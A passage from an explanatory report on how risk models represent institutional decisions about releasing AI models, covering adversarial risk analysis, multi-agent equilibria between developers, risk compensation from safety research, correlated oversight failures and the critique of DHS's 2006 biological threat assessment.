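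The betting arguments are the weaker part of the case because they depend on a definition of probability that both critics have good reason to reject. Spohn's simpler argument matters more to a modeller. Even Levi accepts that an agent could assign probabilities to its own choices, though he objects that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He is right about standard influence diagrams, where the calculation compares the options without using those probabilities.

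### When a laboratory uses a model of itself

The dispute has a practical consequence for a laboratory or government that wants to publish an estimate of the risk it creates. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis spreads from an agent's options to everything that depends on them. If A is an option and E is an event it affects, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

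so anyone who has a probability for E, and knows how A affects it, also has a probability for A. Suppose the developer in the example is choosing between releasing everything, with a 2% risk, and withholding flagged models, with a 0.8% risk. If it publishes an overall risk of 1.4%, it implies a probability of (1.4 − 0.8) / (2 − 0.8), or 50%, that it will ignore its own test.

On Spohn and Levi's view, the developer shouldn't publish the overall risk figure of 1.4% while it is still choosing a policy. It can publish the risk under each policy, because the strong thesis doesn't rule out conditional probabilities. On Hájek's view, it can also publish the overall figure. That figure may be useful to outsiders such as insurers, who want to know what will happen and can't choose the policy.

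But the developer would be wrong to use the overall figure to choose. Suppose it has promised to keep the risk below 1.5%. Its estimate is 1.4%, so it concludes that it has kept its promise and releases everything. The risk is then 2%. The estimate was low only because it included a good chance that the developer would be careful.

A consultant may have no correct risk figure to give a developer. Suppose the developer will release every model if the consultant reports a risk below 1.5%, and will withhold flagged models otherwise. Any report below 1.5% makes the true risk 2%, and any other report makes it 0.8%. Every report is therefore wrong, even though the developer follows a simple rule that the consultant knows. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a related but more general thesis, that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information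 and the agent never chooses at random. The consultant can avoid the problem by reporting two figures, 2% if the developer releases everything and 0.8% if it withholds flagged models. The developer can then see that it will keep its promise only if it withholds flagged models.

In practice, the two sides agree that an institution making a choice now should compare the risk under each option, which means representing the choice as a decision node. They disagree only about whether the institution may also have an overall forecast.

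Levi does allow an agent to predict its own later choices, just as it would predict somebody else's. A government deciding on a licensing law this year can treat its successors' enforcement decisions as chance nodes. If the law would affect those decisions, the model needs an arrow from the law to enforcement, with a probability of strict enforcement under each version of the law. On the strong thesis, the government would have no single overall probability of strict enforcement until it had settled on a law.

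The same reasoning applies inside an organisation. A safety team that advises a company's board should treat its own recommendation as a decision and the board's response as an event. A team that assumes the board will always accept good advice repeats the funder's mistake. The board should not treat the team's forecast of its behaviour as a reason to behave that way.

### Adversarial risk analysis

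When a model treats another party's choice as a chance node, an analyst can use *adversarial risk analysis* to work out the probabilities from that party's own decision problem instead of guessing them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced the method as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, with applications in counterterrorism and competition between companies.

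The other party need not be an enemy. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, give the example of an employee who wants a raise and begins by working out what the boss values. The method takes the side of one agent, here called the analyst, and has four steps:

1. Draw the other party's decision problem as an influence diagram, with its options, what it knows and what it wants.
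2. Put probability distributions on the parts the analyst is unsure about, such as the other party's goals and beliefs.
3. Draw one set of goals and beliefs at random, find the other party's best action, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often each action comes out best, and use these frequencies as the probabilities in a chance node in the analyst's own model.

If the other party can see what the analyst has done before it chooses, the analyst repeats the procedure for each of its own options d:

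P(other party does a | analyst does d) = share of draws in which a is the other party's best action, given d

In the developer example, suppose the funder knows how the test works but not the developer's benefit-to-loss ratio, which it thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Releasing a flagged model carries a 6% chance of catastrophe, so the developer withholds flagged models if its ratio is below 0.06, which the funder considers 60% likely. Releasing an unflagged model carries a 1% chance, so the developer withholds those too if its ratio is below 0.01, which the funder considers 10% likely.

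| Test result | Developer withholds | Developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60% | 40% |
| Unflagged | 10% | 90% |

The test flags 60% of misaligned models and misses 40%, so the developer releases 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 60% of misaligned models. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.2%.

This table looks like the one for a conditional response node, but the funder can recalculate it when circumstances change. With the better test, releasing a flagged model carries a 6.9% chance of catastrophe and releasing an unflagged one carries about 0.3%. The developer now withholds 69% of flagged models and 3% of unflagged ones, and the risk falls to 0.75%. The grant removes 0.45 percentage points of risk. An order to withhold every flagged model would have removed 0.48 points with the old test. In the funder's original model, with its imaginary developer, the grant removed 0.6 points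 and the order removed none.

The funder may also be unsure what the developer believes. If the developer thinks a catastrophe is half as likely as it really is, it withholds 30% of flagged models and 5% of unflagged ones, and the risk is 1.6%. If the funder thinks the developer is equally likely to be right or this optimistic, half the draws should use the correct belief and half the optimistic one, and the overall risk is 1.4%.

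The analyst may even be unsure whether the developer is maximising anything. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty, and separate it from uncertainty about the other party's goals and beliefs and from chance in the outcome. An analyst might, for example, assign a one-third chance that the opponent acts out of habit and a two-thirds chance that it reasons strategically in one of two ways. The draws can include all three types.

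The final table gives a 40% chance that the developer releases a flagged model, but it doesn't show how the same developer's choices are related. If the funder treated the releases of two flagged models as independent events, it would put the chance of both at 16%. The right answer is 40%, because a developer with a ratio above 0.06 releases both and any other developer releases neither. The funder can avoid this error by keeping the ratio in the network as a parent of both decisions. If it then saw the developer release one flagged model, it could infer that the developer's ratio is high and that the developer will probably release the next one.

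The method becomes harder if the two parties choose at the same time. The developer's best action may then depend on what it expects the funder to do, so the funder has to estimate what the developer expects of it, and so on. Banks and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book between Daphne and Apollo. Daphne assumes that Apollo expects her to bid some fraction of what the book is worth to her, without taking him into account. For one guess at that fraction, she calculates that Apollo's best bid is 90% of what the book is worth to him. She thinks that value is between $140 and $200, so she expects him to bid between $126 and $180.

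She could go further and ask what Apollo thinks she thinks he will bid. Experiments suggest that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. Banks and colleagues recommend stopping when the analyst has no more information to use and assigning a deliberately vague distribution at that point.

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, and separately Howard Raiffa, proposed treating an opponent's action as an uncertain event in 1982, before adversarial risk analysis existed. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Roger Myerson were among the critics of this idea. Harsanyi objected that if you know your opponent is rational, you should work out your expectations from that fact instead of choosing them freely. Adversarial risk analysis partly meets this objection by deriving the opponent's action from an optimisation. Banks and colleagues show that the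 method gives the same answer as Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information when the analyst moves first and the opponent sees the move.

The analyst must still choose the distributions, and this choice strongly affects the result. If the funder thought the developer's ratio could be anywhere up to 0.2 instead of 0.1, the developer would withhold half as many models of each kind, and the estimated risk would rise from 1.2% to 1.6%.

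### When several parties choose at once

Sometimes a model has no single client, as when a researcher wants to know how several developers will respond to one another, or how all of them will respond to a new law. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision node and each utility node belongs to a named agent, and each agent tries to maximise its own total utility. Koller and Milch (2001) developed these diagrams in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* as a compact way to represent games.

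*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) uses a deterrence example to show how to move from a one-agent model to a two-agent model. The defender decides whether to send a warning, and the modeller turns the adversary's choice between attacking and holding back into the adversary's own decision node.

With several agents there is no single best policy, because the best policy for one may depend on the policies of the others. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a policy and none could do better by changing only its own. Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if an agent can't find the best rule for the second without considering the rule for the first. Strategic relevance shows which parts of a game a modeller can solve separately. If a regulator publishes a law before a developer chooses, the modeller can find the developer's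 best response to each possible law and then the regulator's best law. If two developers choose at the same time, the modeller usually has to solve for both choices together.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) use the example of a worker who is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree but not their temperament, so no arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 from going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

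If half of all workers are hard-working, this game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the firm hires everybody and nobody goes to university. In another, the firm hires only graduates, so everybody goes. The workers and the firm have the same goals and information in each equilibrium, so a modeller who knew those goals and that information still couldn't predict whether a given worker would have a degree.

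Developers can be in the same position. Suppose two developers each have a model and a test like the one in the invented example. For each, the benefit-to-loss ratio of releasing a flagged model is 0.03 if the other developer withholds its flagged models, and 0.08 if the other releases them, because falling behind would hurt it. The chance of catastrophe from a flagged model is 6%, which is between the two ratios, so each developer does best by copying the other. In the cautious equilibrium, both withhold flagged models, and the combined risk from the two models is about 1.6%. In the reckless equilibrium, both release everything, and the combined risk is about 4%. Carlsmith's example of two countries racing to build superintelligence has the same structure.

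Hammond and colleagues extend multi-agent diagrams to causal games, in which arrows represent causation, so that a modeller can also study interventions. Because a game can have several equilibria, they treat it as a set of probability distributions, one for each equilibrium, and ask what is true in all of them. For the two developers, a modeller can say the risk is at least 1.6% in every equilibrium, but can't give a single figure.

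Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that agents know about in advance from ones they don't, and that distinction matters here too. Suppose the developers are in the reckless equilibrium and a regulator orders one of them to withhold flagged models. If the order is secret, the other developer continues to release everything, and the combined risk falls from about 4% to 2.8%. If the order is public, the other developer learns that it no longer has to keep up and withholds its own flagged models too, so the risk falls to 1.6%. Hammond and colleagues represent this difference by adding a node for each agent's policy, with arrows to it from the parts of the game the agent would adapt to.

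Game theorists have also tried to narrow down the equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) applies some of their methods to these diagrams. One refinement rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out, such as a regulator's threat to close an entire industry over a late report. Another rules out equilibria that would no longer hold if agents occasionally made mistakes. Neither helps with the two developers, because their equilibria involve no threats and each developer would still copy the other if there were a small chance of a mistake.

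Banks and colleagues consider the lack of a clear way to choose between equilibria one of game theory's main weaknesses. They also object to the assumption that players know one another's goals and beliefs, which is unrealistic when companies keep their plans secret. An analyst who needs one figure can assign a probability to each equilibrium. If a funder assigns 25% to the reckless equilibrium and 75% to the cautious one, the combined risk is about 2.2%. The funder should then give both developers' choices a common parent in its network, because the two developers make the same choice in either equilibrium.

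## How can an institution's choice be given inputs, and what does that change?

An institution's response needs inputs before a model can show how a better test, a new law or a less competitive market would change it. Response B in the invented example has two inputs, the test result and competitive pressure. A fuller account of a company deciding whether to withhold an AI model would include at least five:

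- Evidence received, meaning what reaches the people who decide. This may be much less than the test found.
- Authority to act. Someone must have the power to stop the release, and know that they have it.
- Time left before the release, or before any harm becomes irreversible.
- Competitive pressure from rivals, investors and customers.
- The cost of acting, such as lost revenue or damage to a manager's career.

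People may respond more to their competitors than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more careful when this risk could reach 90% than when it could reach only 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

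Rivals' moves did predict players' choices. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The players were individuals in a game, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed. The result is a reason to include rivals' behaviour as an input, but a weak guide to how strongly it affects a company.

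### Five ways to combine the inputs

A full table, like the four-entry one in response B, would need 32 entries for five yes-or-no inputs. But it can represent any pattern, such as a company that gives in to pressure when the evidence is ambiguous and ignores the pressure when the evidence is overwhelming.

A noisy-OR assumes that there are several possible reasons to act and that any one of them might be enough:

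P(withhold) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ)

where each q is the chance that one of the reasons present would lead the company to withhold the model. Suppose a failed test would do so 50% of the time, an employee's complaint 40% and a regulator's letter 30%. If all three arrive, the company withholds the model with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 79%. Authority and time don't fit this formula, because they are requirements and no amount of evidence makes up for their absence. If there is only a 60% chance that someone with authority hears in time, the modeller should multiply the 79% by 0.6, which gives 47%.

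A logistic function adds up the considerations for and against and converts the total into a probability:

P(withhold) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are the inputs and the b's are their weights. For flagged models in response B, z = 1.39 − 2.77 × pressure gives the right answers, 80% when pressure is 0 (low) and 20% when it is 1 (high). It also gives an answer for pressure in between, such as 67% at a quarter of the way up. The same push has different effects in different places. Adding 1.39 to z raises a 50% chance to 80%, but an 80% chance only to 94%.

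A threshold rule is the simplest form, and many companies' written safety policies resemble it:

withhold if s ≥ t, and release otherwise

where s is a measure of danger and t is the limit. A small change in s has no effect unless it crosses the limit. If the company measures danger with a random error, the rule becomes a probability again:

P(withhold) = Φ((s − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical size of the error. With a true danger of 6%, a limit of 4% and a typical error of 2 percentage points, the company withholds the model 84% of the time.

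The last form is noisy utility maximisation, which economists call quantal response. The agent usually picks the better option, but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value:

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(a′))

where U(a) is the utility of option a, the sum covers all the options, and λ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy. In the developer's case, withholding is worth zero and releasing is worth the benefit-to-loss ratio r minus the chance of catastrophe d, so

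P(withhold) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(r − d)))

With λ = 100 and a ratio of 0.03, the developer withholds 95% of flagged models and 12% of unflagged ones. The optimal policy would withhold all flagged models and no unflagged ones.

This form is also a logistic function, but its input is the developer's payoff. If a law doubles the developer's loss from a catastrophe, the modeller halves r and the formula gives the new behaviour. With the other four forms, the modeller has to change the numbers by hand.

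### From management to accidents

Employees make many of the choices that matter in a crisis, and managers shape those choices in advance. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) developed the System-Action-Management method in *The SAM Framework* to include both in a risk model. They begin with a probabilistic model of the physical system, add the decisions and actions of people who affect it, and then add the management factors behind those actions, such as incentives, training and procedures. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that this order is the reverse of the causal order. Starting with the system shows which people, and so which management decisions, affect the risk.

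The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* uses the example of an oil tanker that loses propulsion. At the system level, the ship drifts, runs aground and spills oil. At the action level, poor maintenance makes the loss of propulsion more likely, and a skilled crew is better at controlling the drift. At the management level, budgets and deadlines affect maintenance, and personnel policy affects the crew's skill.

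The framework was partly a response to a study that simply attributed 80% of the risk to human error and 20% to technical failure. The National Academies rejected this split because an analyst who traces causes back far enough can blame people for almost any accident, and because the same mistake may count twice, as a human error and as the technical failure it leads to.

Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, applied the same approach to healthy patients undergoing surgery. Their formula for the risk under a given policy is

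P(accident | policy) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(stateⱼ | policy) × P(eventᵢ | stateⱼ) × P(accident | eventᵢ, stateⱼ)

The events are problems such as a disconnected breathing tube. The states describe the anaesthetist, who may be tired, badly trained, unsupervised or none of these. The state affects how often problems arise and how quickly the anaesthetist notices and corrects them.

The model's overall risk of death or brain damage was 7.12 per 100,000 operations, compared with 0.67 for a problem-free anaesthetist. Unsupervised trainees worked in only 4% of operations but accounted for more than a quarter of the risk. Monthly random drug tests cut the risk by only 1%, although the researchers had expected drug and alcohol abuse to be a leading concern. Recertifying every anaesthetist every three years cut the risk by 29%, because it would catch several common problems at once. Many of the inputs were the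 judgements of a few experts, and other specialists thought some of the figures for unsupervised trainees were too high.

The small effect of drug testing also depends on who replaces the people it removes. Paté-Cornell and colleagues assumed that replacements would have the usual mix of other problems. If every replacement had been problem-free, the same tests would have cut the risk by about 4%. The same question arises in a model of AI governance when a law removes one reckless developer from the market, since another may take its place.

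Response B already fits the formula, with competitive pressure as the developer's state. Suppose the company stops tying bonuses to launch dates, and high pressure then affects 25% of releases instead of 50%. The risk becomes 0.75 × 1.04% + 0.25 × 1.76%, or 1.22%. This assumes that bonuses affect only the release decision. If they also tempt engineers to run an easier test, the modeller needs another arrow, from bonuses to the test result.

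Murphy and Paté-Cornell also separate what people intend from what they carry out. They offer three models of how people form an intention (fully rational, boundedly rational and rule-based) and a fourth of how they carry it out. In the invented example, a developer always intends to withhold flagged models. The risk is 0.8% if it always does so, and 0.92% if 10% of flagged models are released anyway because an instruction arrives late or someone misreads it.

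### Better tests and less pressure

Take the better test from the previous section, which flags 90% of misaligned models instead of 60%. With response A, the fixed probability, the risk stays at 1.4% unless the modeller makes a new guess. With response B, it can be recalculated from

risk = 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − share flagged × share of flagged models withheld)

The better test lowers the risk to 1.1%. Removing competitive pressure without improving the test raises the share of flagged models withheld from 50% to 80% and lowers the risk to 1.04%. Doing both lowers it to 0.56%.

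The two changes save 0.30 and 0.36 percentage points separately, but 0.84 points together. A better test gives the developer more warnings, and less pressure makes it more likely to act on each one. A funder who evaluated the two projects separately and added the results would underestimate the benefit of paying for both. How much of the 0.84 points is due to each change also depends on the order in which they are counted. Removing pressure saves 0.36 points if it comes first and 0.54 if it comes second.

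The same problem appears in a much more detailed model of competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from finishing first, but takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds. When the laboratories race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Removing the contest for first place closes over 90% of the gap between these two cases if it happens before the laboratories have to account for the full danger. On average across the two possible orders, it closes 65%.

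These results are for an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. But because the laboratories choose their speed, the model can show differences between policies that would look the same under a fixed probability. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

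With response C, we can also calculate what a test is worth to the developer:

value of the test = expected utility of the best policy with it − expected utility of the best policy without it

At a benefit-to-loss ratio of 0.03, the best policy is worth 0.016 of the developer's loss with the test and 0.010 without it, so the test is worth 0.006. At a ratio of 0.08, the developer releases everything with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing. A test has value to the developer only if some result would change the developer's decision, which here means a ratio between 0.01 and 0.06.

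A test's value to the developer can differ greatly from its effect on the risk. At a ratio of 0.065, the developer ignores the original test, but a flag from the better one is alarming enough to act on, which cuts the risk from 2% to 0.2%. The developer gains only about 0.001 of its loss, so it would itself have little reason to pay for the improvement.

A test can also raise the risk. At a ratio of 0.015, a developer with no test would release nothing, because the average model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. With the original test, it releases the unflagged models, and the risk rises from zero to 0.8%.

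### When safety research leads to riskier decisions

Suppose researchers find a way to cut the danger a misaligned model poses after release from 10% to 5%. With response A, the risk also halves, from 1.4% to 0.7%, because the developer's behaviour cannot change.

Under response C with a ratio of 0.04, the developer withholds flagged models before the research because each carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. The research lowers that chance to 3%, which is below 4%, so the developer then releases flagged models as well. This is rational for the developer, because it has more models to sell and its expected utility rises from 0.024 to 0.030 of its loss from a catastrophe. But the total risk of catastrophe, which everyone else also bears, rises from 0.8% to 1.0%.

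Whether this happens depends on the developer's ratio.

| Benefit-to-loss ratio | Risk before the research | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Above 0.06 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, as the funder in the previous section believed, the research cuts the average risk from 1.2% to 0.8%, a reduction of a third instead of a half.

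The increase at 0.04 also depends on how sharply the developer responds. With quantal response and λ = 100, the developer already releases some flagged models before the research and still withholds some afterwards. The risk then falls slightly, from 0.90% to 0.83%. With λ = 200, the risk rises from 0.82% to 0.93%. A modeller who is unsure how consistently a company follows its own interests should therefore be more confident that some of the benefit will disappear than that the risk will rise.

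Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* why they may not. Seat belts and bicycle helmets may encourage people to take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Companies competing to build the best AI may use the whole safety gain to build more powerful systems, leaving the risk unchanged.

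In their model, a safety improvement always helps if companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they cannot respond by taking more risk. It may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. In the invented example, the developer with a ratio of 0.08 already releases everything, so halving the danger halves the risk. More careful companies may need a larger improvement. At a ratio of 0.04, the risk falls from 0.8% to about 0.5% as research removes the first third of the danger. The developer then starts to release flagged models, and the risk jumps to about 1.3%. Research has to remove more than 60% of the danger to bring the risk back below 0.8%.

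Modeling Cooperation considers an overall increase in risk very unlikely in practice, because in its model the increase requires two restrictive assumptions. One is that the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance, and the other concerns how performance determines the winner. The increase in the invented example comes from a different assumption, that the developer must either release a model or withhold it. A company that could also release flagged models to a few trusted customers would respond more gradually.

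Safety improvements can increase spending on performance for another reason. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay on modelling AI governance, companies compete for a prize that disappears if any of them causes a disaster. In the simplest version, two identical companies compete for a prize worth 1, and each spends Q/4 on performance, where Q is the chance that neither causes a disaster. If cheaper safety raises Q from 50% to 80%, spending on performance rises by 60%, because the prize is more likely to survive. Safety still improves overall in this model. Making performance cheaper increases performance but not safety.

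Safety work from outside a company may also replace work that the company would have paid for. If a company wants $10 million of research into making its products reliable and a charity provides $4 million of it, the company may cut its own budget to $6 million. This is most likely for research with an obvious commercial use, and much less likely for theoretical work or methods of verifying an international agreement, which a company has little reason to fund.

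*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more hopeful account of how companies decide. It describes a company that will accept safety measures up to a fixed total cost, perhaps because valued employees might otherwise leave. If the employees choose the measures well, a cheaper technique leaves room for another, so research that lowers costs leads to more safety. But Redwood Research warns that this does not hold if the company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because it then chooses whatever reassures them at the lowest cost. A modeller would have to put these groups' approval in the utility node, and the actual danger would matter only as far as they could see it.

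*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) focuses more on the research itself. It warns that attempts to make AI safer can bring dangers forward if they also make it more capable. For example, a system that understands the world better may have fewer accidents, but it can also do more. The paper proposes that researchers report both effects and favour work that improves safety without adding general capabilities. This would not prevent the increase in the invented example, where the research adds no capabilities and changes only the developer's willingness to release.

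Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, present the most extreme version of the worry. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from a greater height. Similarly, if AI is sure to fail eventually and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, then a safety measure that delays the first failure makes it worse. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply:

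- Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage.
- Others accept that failure will come but want to limit the harm, like someone who puts a net under the climber.
- Holists look beyond the first failure. A more serious accident may teach people more, or the benefits of AI in the meantime may outweigh the damage.

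Whether safety measures reduce expected damage can depend on what people do after a failure. In an invented example with five generations of AI, a failure in each generation does twice as much damage as one in the generation before. If people stop development after the first failure, cutting the chance of failure per generation from 50% to 25% raises the expected damage from 2.5 to 3.3 times that of a first-generation failure, so safety measures backfire. But cutting the chance from 10% to 5% lowers the expected damage from 2.2 to 1.3 times that amount, because development will probably finish without any failure. If people carry on after every failure, halving the chance always halves the expected damage. Safety measures backfire in this example only if an early failure leads people to stop and later failures remain likely.

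### Institutions that fail together

Suppose a company's safety committee, an outside auditor and a regulator could each prevent the release of a dangerous AI system on their own, but each fails to act half the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time.

Now suppose they all face the same political and commercial pressure to approve new models. In half of cases the pressure is strong and each body fails 90% of the time. In the other half it is weak and each fails 10% of the time. Each body still fails half the time overall, but all three fail together in

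0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

of cases, almost three times as often. A modeller who knew only each body's own record could not tell these two situations apart. After the first two bodies have failed, the third fails 89% of the time.

The shared pressure also changes which remedy is best. If the failures were independent, adding a fourth body with the same record would halve the chance that every body fails, to 6.25%. With the shared pressure, adding that body would lower the chance only from 36.5% to 32.8%. Keeping the original three bodies and making the pressure weak in every case would lower the chance to 0.1%.

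Technical safeguards can share a weakness too, like the security sensors in Shachter's example that ran on one power supply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case out of ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case out of ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

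Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, one of which is that developers won't pay for safety. In their tentative analysis, the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training methods share nearly all their other weaknesses. Two techniques with fewer weaknesses are much more expensive or reduce performance much more. A company under pressure to save money may therefore choose several safeguards that all fail in the same circumstances, which would make its choice a shared cause of failures that look purely technical.

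Institutions can also take less care when they rely on each other. If each of the three bodies fails 60% of the time instead of 50% because it knows the other two will check, all three fail in 21.6% of cases, even without any shared pressure. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a related danger in a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. This could happen, for example, if the first company did less safety work because it expected the specialist to make up the difference. In the same game, stronger and better-placed rules can improve both safety and performance and leave both companies better off.

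## Does modelling human choice improve risk estimates in other fields?

Invented examples can show how a risk estimate might change when a model lets people respond to their circumstances, but they can't show whether real estimates improve. Three other fields have more experience with modelling human choice, and each has mostly studied a different question. Terrorism analysts have argued about whether modelling attackers' choices changes which defences look best. Nuclear engineers have tested whether analysts who use the same method agree on how likely operators are to fail. Epidemiologists have tested whether forecasts are more accurate when the people in a model react to danger.

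### Attackers as random events

In 2004, a US presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regularly assess the threat of biological weapons. The first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the number of deaths DHS expected from each.

DHS used an event tree with 17 stages. In the tree, terrorists choose how often to attack, then one of eight types of target, then an agent. Later stages cover how they obtain, produce and transport the agent, and whether the authorities stop them. Experts gave a probability for each outcome at every stage. The tree for a single agent could in theory have 350 million paths, but many ended early. The largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios.

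DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The review committee objected in the council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) that the tree treated every human choice as a random event. The probability that terrorists would choose an agent could depend on earlier stages of the tree, but not on how many people the attack would kill. If an agent turned out to be far deadlier than scientists had thought, the tree would show more deaths from it but the same chance that terrorists would use it. The committee wanted such probabilities to be calculated from a model of what attackers want instead of supplied by experts. It also expected all the probabilities in the tree to change after any real attack, because the US had acted so differently after September 11, 2001.

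The tree also assigned probabilities to US officials' decisions. DHS was therefore forecasting some choices that it and other agencies could make, which does little to help them choose. DHS also scaled the results so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, which made them even less useful for these decisions. The committee pointed out that if better detectors and quarantines cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the scaled numbers would change.

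The committee proposed three alternatives in another chapter, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. One was a decision tree drawn from the terrorists' point of view, and another was a game-theory model. The third was an optimisation with three moves. The government invests in defences that attackers can see, the attackers choose the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The best investment is the d that solves

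min over d, max over a, min over m of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)]

where D is the expected damage from attack a against defences d, and M is the part of it that the emergency response m prevents.

Modelling an attacker's choice can reverse the ranking of two defences, as an invented example shows. Suppose the government can afford a vaccine against only one of two agents. Agent X would kill 10,000 people and agent Y would kill 6,000, and each vaccine prevents 90% of the deaths from its agent. Experts think an attacker would choose Y 70% of the time because it is easier to make. If those probabilities are the same whichever vaccine the government buys, the vaccine against Y is better because it leaves 3,420 expected deaths (0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 600) rather than 4,500. But if the attacker sees which vaccine the government has bought and picks the deadlier option, the vaccine against X is better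 because it leaves 6,000 deaths rather than 10,000.

The committee acknowledged that planning against the worst attack is very conservative. Even so, it advised the government not to base decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

### The defence of attack probabilities

DHS rejected the conclusion that its assessment was unusable. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and decisions when they gave their probabilities. One member of the committee, Stephen Pollock, had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. DHS had also run a simpler analysis in parallel that scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the event tree's priorities. This suggests that much of the ranking did not depend on the method, though both methods could still be wrong about what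 terrorists would do.

DHS's best argument against the alternatives was that an attacker who always picks the most damaging option has to know which option that is. DHS said that even the US government, after a decade of detailed modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would use the damage that terrorists expect to do, which is much harder to find out. In the vaccine example, an attacker might wrongly believe that Y was still deadlier after the government had bought the vaccine against it. The attacker would then still choose Y, and the vaccine against Y would be the better purchase after all.

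Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, made a more general case for asking experts how likely an attack is. Intelligence agencies already make such judgements, but usually in words, which people can interpret differently. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood a much lower one. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

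Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating the probability of attack under current defences, motives and capabilities, then estimating it again for any new defence. They add that officials should see both estimates, because analysts often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence.

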